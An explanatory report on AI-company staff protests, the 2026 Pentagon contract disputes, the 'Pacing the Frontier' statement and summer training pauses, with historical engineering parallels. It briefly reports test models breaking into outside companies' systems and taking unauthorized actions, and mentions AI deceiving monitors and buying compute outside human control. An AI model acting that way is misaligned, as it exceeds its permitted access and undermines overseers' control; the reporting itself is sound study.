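In April 2024 employees who wanted Google to drop the contract held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California, including one in the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Google kept the contract and said the employees it dismissed had disrupted their colleagues' work, while the organisers said some had only been watching.

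Google responded more harshly in 2024 partly because the protesters occupied offices, whereas those in 2018 had signed a letter. Still, anyone at Google who considered joining a later protest knew that the company had dismissed dozens of people for the 2024 one.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, helped write the announcement. He later said in an interview that nothing had changed, because the basic principle had always been that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh its harms.

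Alexander Turner, a research scientist who has since left the company, rejects that defense in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it when the benefits look large. The 2018 version listed things Google would not do, and staff could check whether it was doing them. The new version depends on a judgment that only managers can make, often from information only they have.

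### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted to bar the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human control. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

In late February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to agree. It said that if Anthropic refused, it would cancel the contract and designate the company a "supply-chain risk," a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to get the model anyway.

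Anthropic's leaders refused, and the government canceled the company's contracts and applied the label. Staff may well have agreed with the refusal, but nobody has shown that they forced it, so it is evidence of the company's willingness to lose money, not of staff power.

In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder at first counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half gave their names (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). It eventually came close to 1,000 (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open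 letter urging limits*). A separate group of workers demanded that Google, Microsoft and Amazon reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*).

The signers tried to counter the race argument by asking the two main rivals to refuse together. This failed almost at once, because OpenAI announced its own deal within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

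One forum writer called the letter the best case staff could hope for, with a simple moral issue, a clear opponent and support across companies. The writer thought nobody would organise a similar petition about how to test a model for deception. Disputes over catastrophic risk will often depend on technical questions like that one, and worried employees disagree among themselves about the answers.

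Nolan reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) that Anthropic sued on March 9 and that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Microsoft also filed a brief, but Google did not.

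The courts have since divided. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The Pentagon had also relied on a second legal basis, which an appeals court in Washington upheld by two votes to one on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The second ruling supports the limits on using Claude in the military and in contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further challenge (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Neither ruling is known to have depended on the staff brief.

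### OpenAI's deal and its revision

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and it said its own contract protected them. Critics found wide loopholes in the wording. Some employees objected, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned. She said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got."

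Sam Altman then apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. By May, the part of the contract that OpenAI had published seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, made this assessment but cautioned that unpublished parts might undermine the guarantee (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

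Staff had asked OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the company signed a contract, which it later softened. It is unclear how much employees influenced that change, because they, customers and outside lawyers all complained within days of one another. A researcher who threatens to leave probably worries the company more than a customer who cancels a $20 subscription, but there were many more customers, and only one senior employee is known to have left over the deal.

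### A call to stop doing good work

While others urged OpenAI's staff to resign, a post on an online forum suggested that they stay and stop doing good work. It suggested ignoring bugs, not checking AI-written code, leaving unplugged cables or water leaks for someone else to fix, and focusing on office politics. The writer reasoned that canceled subscriptions would hardly hurt a company that relies on investors' money, and that anyone fired for slacking could find another job during an AI boom.

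Most replies were hostile, including some from people who consider OpenAI dangerous. One commenter, who had protested outside its offices, said an employee who had lost faith in the company should just quit. Another wrote that someone who secretly turns against one employer gives everyone else she deals with reason to distrust her.

The writer answered that OpenAI had broken the agreement first, by abandoning the charitable mission that many people had joined for. A defender added that employees agree to do certain work for pay, not to pursue whatever the chief executive wants. Others distinguished sabotage from working to rule, an old union tactic in which staff do no more than their contracts require.

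Commenters also disagreed about the effect of weakening OpenAI. Some thought it would only help Google or Elon Musk's xAI win, and that doing alignment research badly would be among the worst things an employee could do. One replied that if any leading company slowed down, AGI would probably arrive later and the others would feel less pressure to hurry. The writer admitted writing the post quickly and offered to replace it with a better one.

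Nobody has shown that any OpenAI employee followed the advice, though careful slacking would be hard to detect. Slacking has a basic flaw as a protest because it is neither exit nor voice. Managers who don't know why the work has got worse can't respond by changing the policy. Slacking would be a particularly bad response to catastrophic risk, since an engineer who ignores bugs in a dangerous model makes it more dangerous without necessarily delaying its release.

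### One employee's plan to stop Google

Turner spent early 2026 trying to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. He thought Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if a few hard-to-replace people, or perhaps even one, were ready to leave. Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project, had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

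The plan is close to a practical test of the argument from scarcity. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the two limits. Several senior employees indicated they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal to give Dean something specific to ask for, and brought it when the two had lunch on March 17. Turner suggested that Dean head a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an assessment.

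Senior managers kept telling Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders cared about these issues and would not sign. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected them to sign, but could not persuade the managers. Reassurance like this can prevent a protest without any threat, because worried employees wait to see what the company decides and find out only after the contract is signed.

In late April, more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports their argument that Google could not see how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet. Google still signed a contract that allows "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous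 weapons without proper human control, but it gives Google no veto and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock thought the contract weaker than OpenAI's.

About 1,000 people signed the letter, roughly half a percent of Alphabet's workforce, and Turner resigned. The letter's organisers promised to continue, saying "Maven is not over" (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*).

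The campaign did have one measurable effect, on the Pentagon rather than on Google. Turner cites a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the court brief added to their doubts. Google signed seven weeks after the brief.

Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal, and infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. This assumes the threat would have worked, but Dean may have made one in private and failed. In August he left with several other prominent researchers to found a company, and Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, which suggests a threat would at least have got Pichai's attention. Dean said they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, links the upheaval at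 DeepMind to problems unrelated to the Pentagon.

Turner also links this dispute to catastrophic risk. One of the better ways to catch an AI deceiving people is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He doubts that a closed military network will have people trained to do this, so an AI with dangerous aims would be harder to notice there.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

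DeepMind's staff have a particular grievance because the founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on a promise that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. In May 2024, almost 200 employees signed a letter calling for an end to military contracts, but the contracts continued. In 2025, about 300 employees in London sought to join a union.

More people left Google in October 2026. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), which relays a BBC report, AI researcher Andreas Kirsch thought Google's oversight was inadequate both for military work and for building superintelligence safely. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had joined in 2023 to work on power grids. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and she resigned about six months later. She told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and that,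 in principle, she could never criticize Google for the rest of her life. Google said it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

On November 12 two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Talks about voluntary recognition had already failed. A union official said managers had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while the company said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by December 1 supporters expected 1,200 London employees to vote soon.

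The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that lets armed forces automate killing. They may not get it even if they win the ballot, because British law would oblige Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Such a right would protect employees who refuse, but it wouldn't stop the project, because a manager could still give their work to someone else.

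### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

The size of the contracts explains little. Google expected Maven to bring in $250 million a year, more than the $200 million total value of Anthropic's contract. But the penalty for refusing had changed. Google lost a contract in 2018, whereas by 2026 it had just watched the Pentagon try to stop every military contractor from doing business with a competitor. Google also held many other government contracts and was fighting the Justice Department in antitrust cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who used to work at Google, had guessed in 2025 that the company dropped its weapons pledge because it feared the administration.

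Another decision from the same winter supports this explanation. On February 11, two weeks before the ultimatum to Anthropic, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. Google could apparently still turn down military work when it had little to lose by refusing.

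Staff were also less organised. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026 Google did not announce the Pentagon deal to its staff, and some of them had not heard of the letter against it. Turner found people to sign his petition by writing privately to those who had put a heart on his messages in a discussion channel. These obstacles and the memory of the 2024 dismissals may explain much of the fall from 4,000 signatures to 1,000. A change in opinion may also explain much of it, since others shared Hassabis's view that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies needed AI for their defence.

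The job market had weakened for ordinary engineers, who had seen layoffs across the industry and heard that AI might replace them. But it had strengthened for the leading AI researchers, who should therefore have had more power than in 2018. Even so, no one of Dean's standing is known to have threatened to quit over the deal.

Competition is the least convincing explanation for why staff protests clearly won only in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft were ready to take Google's place that year, and Google still gave way. By May 2026, so many companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms that managers could argue more plausibly that a rival would do the work if they refused, but they could have made the same argument in 2018. The penalty for refusing seems to have mattered most, but nobody can be sure, because there is only one clear victory to compare against and many things changed at once.

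### How long the concessions lasted

| Concession | Made | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Google lets the Maven contract lapse | June 1, 2018 | Google has not announced a return to Maven, but agreed to supply AI for classified military work after almost eight years |
| Google promises not to build AI for weapons | June 7, 2018 | Removed after six years and eight months |
| OpenAI promises to revise its Pentagon contract | March 2026 | A guarantee on surveillance appeared to be in place in May 2026 |

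The Nimbus protests and the DeepMind letters won no concession. The weapons pledge lasted longer than many corporate promises, and Turner credits it with Google's decision in 2018 to drop a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. But Google had made the pledge to calm a protest, and only the prospect of another protest kept Google to it. Alphabet had about 190,000 employees by the end of 2025, so more than half of them would have joined after the 2018 protest even if nobody had left since.

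Turner tried to design a safeguard that would be harder to undo. Under his proposal, if Google's leaders overruled the review body, everyone working on AI would learn of it in a yearly report. The leaders could abolish the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved violations it had found. Staff would have had time to object before a safeguard disappeared, whereas they learned that the weapons pledge was gone when Google announced it in February 2025.

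## The July 2026 staff statement on slowing AI development

*Pacing the Frontier*, which staff of several competing AI companies published on July 28, 2026, addressed its only request to the US government. The employees who protested against military work, by contrast, wanted their company to give up a contract.

### What the statement asked for

The statement is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to this, and that AI might then advance too fast for people to understand or control. They added that the world might need more time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools that would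 let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

Stan points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that the statement is not a call to stop. The signers also don't ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers: "They don't want a pause." Wildeford said they want only the option of one.

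The statement doesn't describe the tools. At least one would have to let companies check that their rivals had slowed down, because otherwise each would suspect the others of training in secret. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, links to research that might help. It found that someone with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could therefore rerun part of a company's reported work and see whether the results matched.

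### Who signed

akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, for instance at the startup Thinking Machines. Nearly a quarter of the signers (267) were anonymous. The total reached 1,224 the next day, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, gives it as 1,324 in early August.

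Some of the signers run the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed with four of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind signed, and so did Anca Dragan, whom he takes his concerns to there. Leo Gao, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon are also on the first day's list. Notebookcheck reports that the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, signed later.

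The signers hold a wide range of jobs. Anthropic's include a recruiter and a salesperson, who would have little direct say over a release. But at least five of OpenAI's signers work on pretraining, and one of them leads the company's pretraining systems. The argument from scarcity depends on employees like these, and some of them were worried enough to say so publicly.

Notebookcheck reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement. *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Allwork.Space, says only that they supported it. About 86% of the eventual signers had signed by the end of the first day, so somebody had probably collected most of the names before publication. Only about 190 more had signed by early August, although the statement was in the news and few people at these companies can have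 missed it.

### What the signature rates mean

On the evening of July 28, the AI researcher Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the statement's website for each company's name and took the headcounts from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced the results:

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
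| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

The headcounts are rough because LinkedIn counts anyone who names a company as their employer, which can include contractors and people who have left. Its figure for Anthropic is close to the 5,300 that the company reported two months later, but its figure for OpenAI is more than twice the roughly 4,500 in Palazzolo's July chart. With 4,500 employees, OpenAI's share would be 7.8%, and most of the gap between it and Anthropic would disappear. Some Google signers work outside DeepMind, including one in Google Cloud's media and entertainment business, so DeepMind's own share was probably below 1.9%.

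Even exact shares would not measure support. If 500 of a company's 5,000 employees sign, the share is 10%, but the number who agree with the statement could be 3,000, with one in six of them signing, or just the 500 who signed.

Some people who agreed with the statement will have left it unsigned because they disliked putting their names to anything political or doubted that Washington would listen. Others may have found it too weak. The list would therefore omit both people who want AI companies to stop immediately and people who think the danger is science fiction. Signatures can also overstate concern, because an Anthropic employee with no strong view could please her chief executive by signing.

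Senior people seem to have signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on them, and wrote that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. If so, a company's overall signing rate is weak evidence about the small group who would have to carry out a dangerous release.

### An earlier guess

Before the statement, one participant in an online forum discussion said they would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of employees at AI companies publicly asked for everyone, including themselves, to be stopped. More than 1,000 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day.

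But they signed something much milder. An employee can want a way to slow AI development and still hope that nobody ever uses it. One OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping."

The comments some signers left are a better test of the guess. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. But only 70 people left a comment on the first day, and many asked just for the option to slow down. The number who publicly said they would rather everyone stopped may well have been below 50, as the participant had guessed.

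The same participant worried that a public statement could embarrass a company and make its senior managers see safety researchers as troublemakers. Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could be fairly sure that wouldn't happen, since their chief executive had signed it too.

### Whether this was resistance

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The day after it appeared, Sam Altman told reporters, "We helped participate in the language on that," according to SmarterX, citing a Bloomberg report. It isn't clear how far OpenAI itself was involved, because Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman credited OpenAI's researchers, while another Axios article reports that he credited the company.

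The statement is good evidence that many employees are worried about losing control of AI, but it doesn't show what they would do if their company ignored that worry for profit. Their employers helped write the statement, so signing it was not an act of resistance. The staff who signed gave up no shares and put nobody's job at obvious risk, and the companies gave up nothing by agreeing.

Google's and Meta's positions were less clear. Meta declined to comment on the statement, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN's request, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The 253 Google and Meta employees who signed on the first day had no public endorsement from their companies to rely on, although they could see their own vice presidents on the list. Many signers stayed anonymous, which suggests that some expected trouble, though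 they may only have wanted privacy. If so many hid their names on a statement that executives had signed, more would presumably do so on one that executives opposed.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that an open letter from employees works when it puts pressure on their management, as the November 2023 letter did at OpenAI. This reader expected little from a letter meant to change US policy, because the government did not want to cede important decisions to international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed and wrote that policymakers know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

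Only one of the best-known signers seems to have asked the companies to do anything. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like them to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A company that ignored this request would have been easier to criticize, because its leaders could not have said they were waiting for the government. But Schulman made his request in a personal comment, and the other signers had not agreed to it.

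### Praise and criticism of the wording

Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and said it increased his hope that humanity would survive. He particularly admired that the letter called for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, used the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause", and did not spell out that AI might kill everyone. These choices allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about how large the danger was or when to act.

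Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the statement clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024." He objected most to its opening claim that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might make possible.

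He also thought the public would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to refer to models that break out of a test, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity. He wanted the statement to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. The two men agree about the danger but disagree about the purpose of a statement. A vague text with 1,300 names probably does more than a blunt one with 100 to show politicians that concern is widespread, but the blunt one would be more useful for predicting what staff would do in an emergency. An engineer who wants better security and one who expects extinction could both sign the vague text, but they would probably react very differently to an order to release a dangerous model.

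### The training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training that summer, after disclosing that models under test had broken into outside companies' computer systems.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI began restricting how its research systems ran frontier models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold. The changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

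OpenAI had held back finished models before, such as GPT-2 in 2019, but mtslive notes in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* that it had never paused training on its own. The pause counts against the strongest form of the race argument, which says a company can't slow down unless its rivals do. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would put safety ahead of profit, because any company has a financial reason to prevent accidents it would survive, while a release with a small chance of killing everyone might give no warning first.

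Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, says the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then. Fortune (2026) pointed out that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, which makes a delay especially unwelcome. Still, the pauses were partial and short, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) concluded that "neither is stopping."

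OpenAI began training a larger model on August 28, ten days after announcing its pause, as Nolan reported at the time of Coxon's resignation. This may or may not have been the training run that was on hold. In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI had resumed training by October 24, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

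### The September essays and the White House accord

Pachocki wrote in his September 6 essay, "An Alien Mind", that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," Axios reports. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in his own essay that AI agents might eventually earn money and buy computing power outside human control. Amodei's plan for slowing development followed on September 12. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right," and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

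Pachocki, Ball and Amodei all signed the July statement, but not necessarily because their staff had persuaded them. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, almost eight weeks earlier, and its leaders may have made it easier for employees to sign.

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, complained that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI employees who signed the July statement had asked the government for tools to control the pace of AI, which could include audits. If OpenAI was lobbying against audits, those employees disagreed with it in a way the statement did not show.

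The government came closest to granting the request with the White House accord of late September. Staff had asked for a way to slow everyone down, but the accord is a voluntary promise by six companies and sets no limit on speed.

### How much staff can take credit for

The statement probably did little to cause the pauses. OpenAI had started to restrict its research before July 28. It says it slowed down because of the break-ins and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it doesn't mention pressure from staff. According to Nolan, OpenAI had also promised in its safety policy to pause development if a model reached the highest level of risk.

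Anthropic mentions the statement in its August post, but not as a reason for its pause. It distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the whole field, which needs governments. The pause is an example of the first, and Anthropic mentions the statement when discussing the second. Some of Anthropic's largest sacrifices also came before the statement. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and that spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

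The break-ins may well explain much of the support for the statement too. OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, a week before the statement came out, and Nolan describes widespread alarm inside the companies. If the break-ins led both staff to sign and managers to pause, the statement and the pause would have coincided even if neither influenced the other. A better test would be a summer with only a similar statement or only an incident.

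Staff influenced the pauses more directly through their jobs, because someone had to investigate the break-ins, explain to managers how serious they were and decide which experiments could safely restart. Under OpenAI's new rules, its safety, security and research teams must halt an activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. An engineer who stops a run under that rule is doing what her company asked, so she needs much less courage than one who refuses an order, though the company can change the rule.

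Within seven weeks of the statement, OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's post and Amodei's essay had all used the statement's term, "pace" or "pacing", which Axios called the "more anodyne" term. It is uncertain whether the companies took it from the statement, because OpenAI had helped with the wording and Altman was already using the word on a podcast the day the statement came out.

The statement more clearly succeeded in showing staff at rival companies how many of their competitors' employees shared their concern. Schulman signed for this reason, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. An engineer at OpenAI could now read the names of Google employees who might support a slowdown. Coxon, Josh Engels and Sofia Liguori were on the first day's list, and all three had left their companies by the end of October. The organisers had also shown that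 they could gather more than a thousand names across four competitors. The conditional pledge to stop work would need the same kind of network, but its signatories would be risking their pay.

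## What staff did in other industries

Signing a statement that executives have also signed is much easier than opposing those executives the night before a launch. No AI company employee is known to have received an order that they expected would kill people within hours, but engineers in other industries have faced something close to that.

### The Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA. O-rings sealed the joints between the rocket segments, and from 1982 NASA classed these seals as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in an internal memo that unless a full-time team worked on the joints, the company risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities." The Online Ethics Center reproduces the memo.

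On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the next morning's launch time. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct what they did that night:

1. At 8:45 p.m. they presented their data to NASA managers by teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.
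2. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.
3. Thiokol's staff muted the line and talked for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued until they realised that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat."
4. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA, where a manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed. Nobody spoke.

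Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

Given Hardy's answer, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation. The company sided with its engineers for about two hours, but the engineers did not make the final decision. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer, against their engineers' views.

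Thiokol's objections stopped two levels below the top at NASA. Four officials above Hardy's colleagues, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of the objections. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. He said this after the disaster, when it was easy to say, but nobody had given him the chance to wait. Rohin Shah sees his safety team at Google DeepMind as advisers to the people who decide, which works only if the advice reaches those people.

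The engineers also faced a reversed burden of proof. Normally they had to show NASA that the rocket was ready to fly, but that night Lund felt he had to prove that it would fail. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he didn't have the data, and another participant pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. An AI safety team with a worrying but ambiguous test result would have the same difficulty if its managers demanded proof of danger before delaying a release.

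Almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, but none went over their managers' heads to the launch director. Boisjoly testified that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers, and that he saw no point in doing more. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers after the call, but they told him it was not his concern. According to the Online Ethics Center, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly an award in 1988 for trying to prevent the disaster.

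### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's staff had years to object to the design of the 737 MAX. JURIST reports in *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo, led the company to cut costs and protect its production schedule. The plane had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensors set off MCAS when it wasn't needed, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

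Some Boeing employees had seen the danger in the 737 MAX, but internal messages show that the company dismissed staff concerns about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that pilots and engineers were among those who raised concerns about the plane, and that the concerns never reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the plane.

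Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 a Boeing employee authorized to do some of the FAA's safety work on its behalf raised concerns inside the company, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. The employee was unusually well placed to tell the FAA about these concerns but did not. Boeing made no adequate change to the design.

Thiokol's engineers had a single decision to oppose, and a deadline. At Boeing, an engineer who asked about the sensor could get a reassuring reply by email and go back to work without having to choose between her job and the passengers' safety. Much of the workforce probably didn't realise how serious the problem was. Congressional investigators blamed mistakes by Boeing's engineers as well as deception by the company (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020).

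Levin also puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. So the company had a strong financial reason to listen to its worried employees, and it still didn't. An AI company could likewise misjudge a terrible risk and take it, even if doing so was bad for its shareholders.

### The Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the atomic bomb resemble today's AI researchers more than rocket or aircraft engineers do. They knew they were making something extraordinarily dangerous, and many had joined because they thought Germany might otherwise win the race to build it.

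In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat describes resigning from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in late 1944, when his reason for working on the bomb disappeared. When he asked to leave, an intelligence officer produced a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but the officer still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not learn his real reason, and they lost the one person who might have prompted them to reconsider. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

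Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Leo Gao gives a similar description of OpenAI, where he says many people enjoy the work and few dwell on extinction.

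Staff at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. On June 1, 1945, the committee advising on the bomb recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior physicist, told the Chicago staff about the recommendation, and seven scientists under James Franck wrote a reply within days.

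In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust other countries would need to agree on controls. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. They added that if an arms race was inevitable, America should delay revealing the bomb, because its lead would keep growing.

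The scientists sent their arguments through official channels, and a panel of senior scientists that included Compton advised the government. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2009). Military censors inked out parts of the Franck Report, and one changed its description of the bomb from a million times more destructive than earlier weapons to a thousand times.

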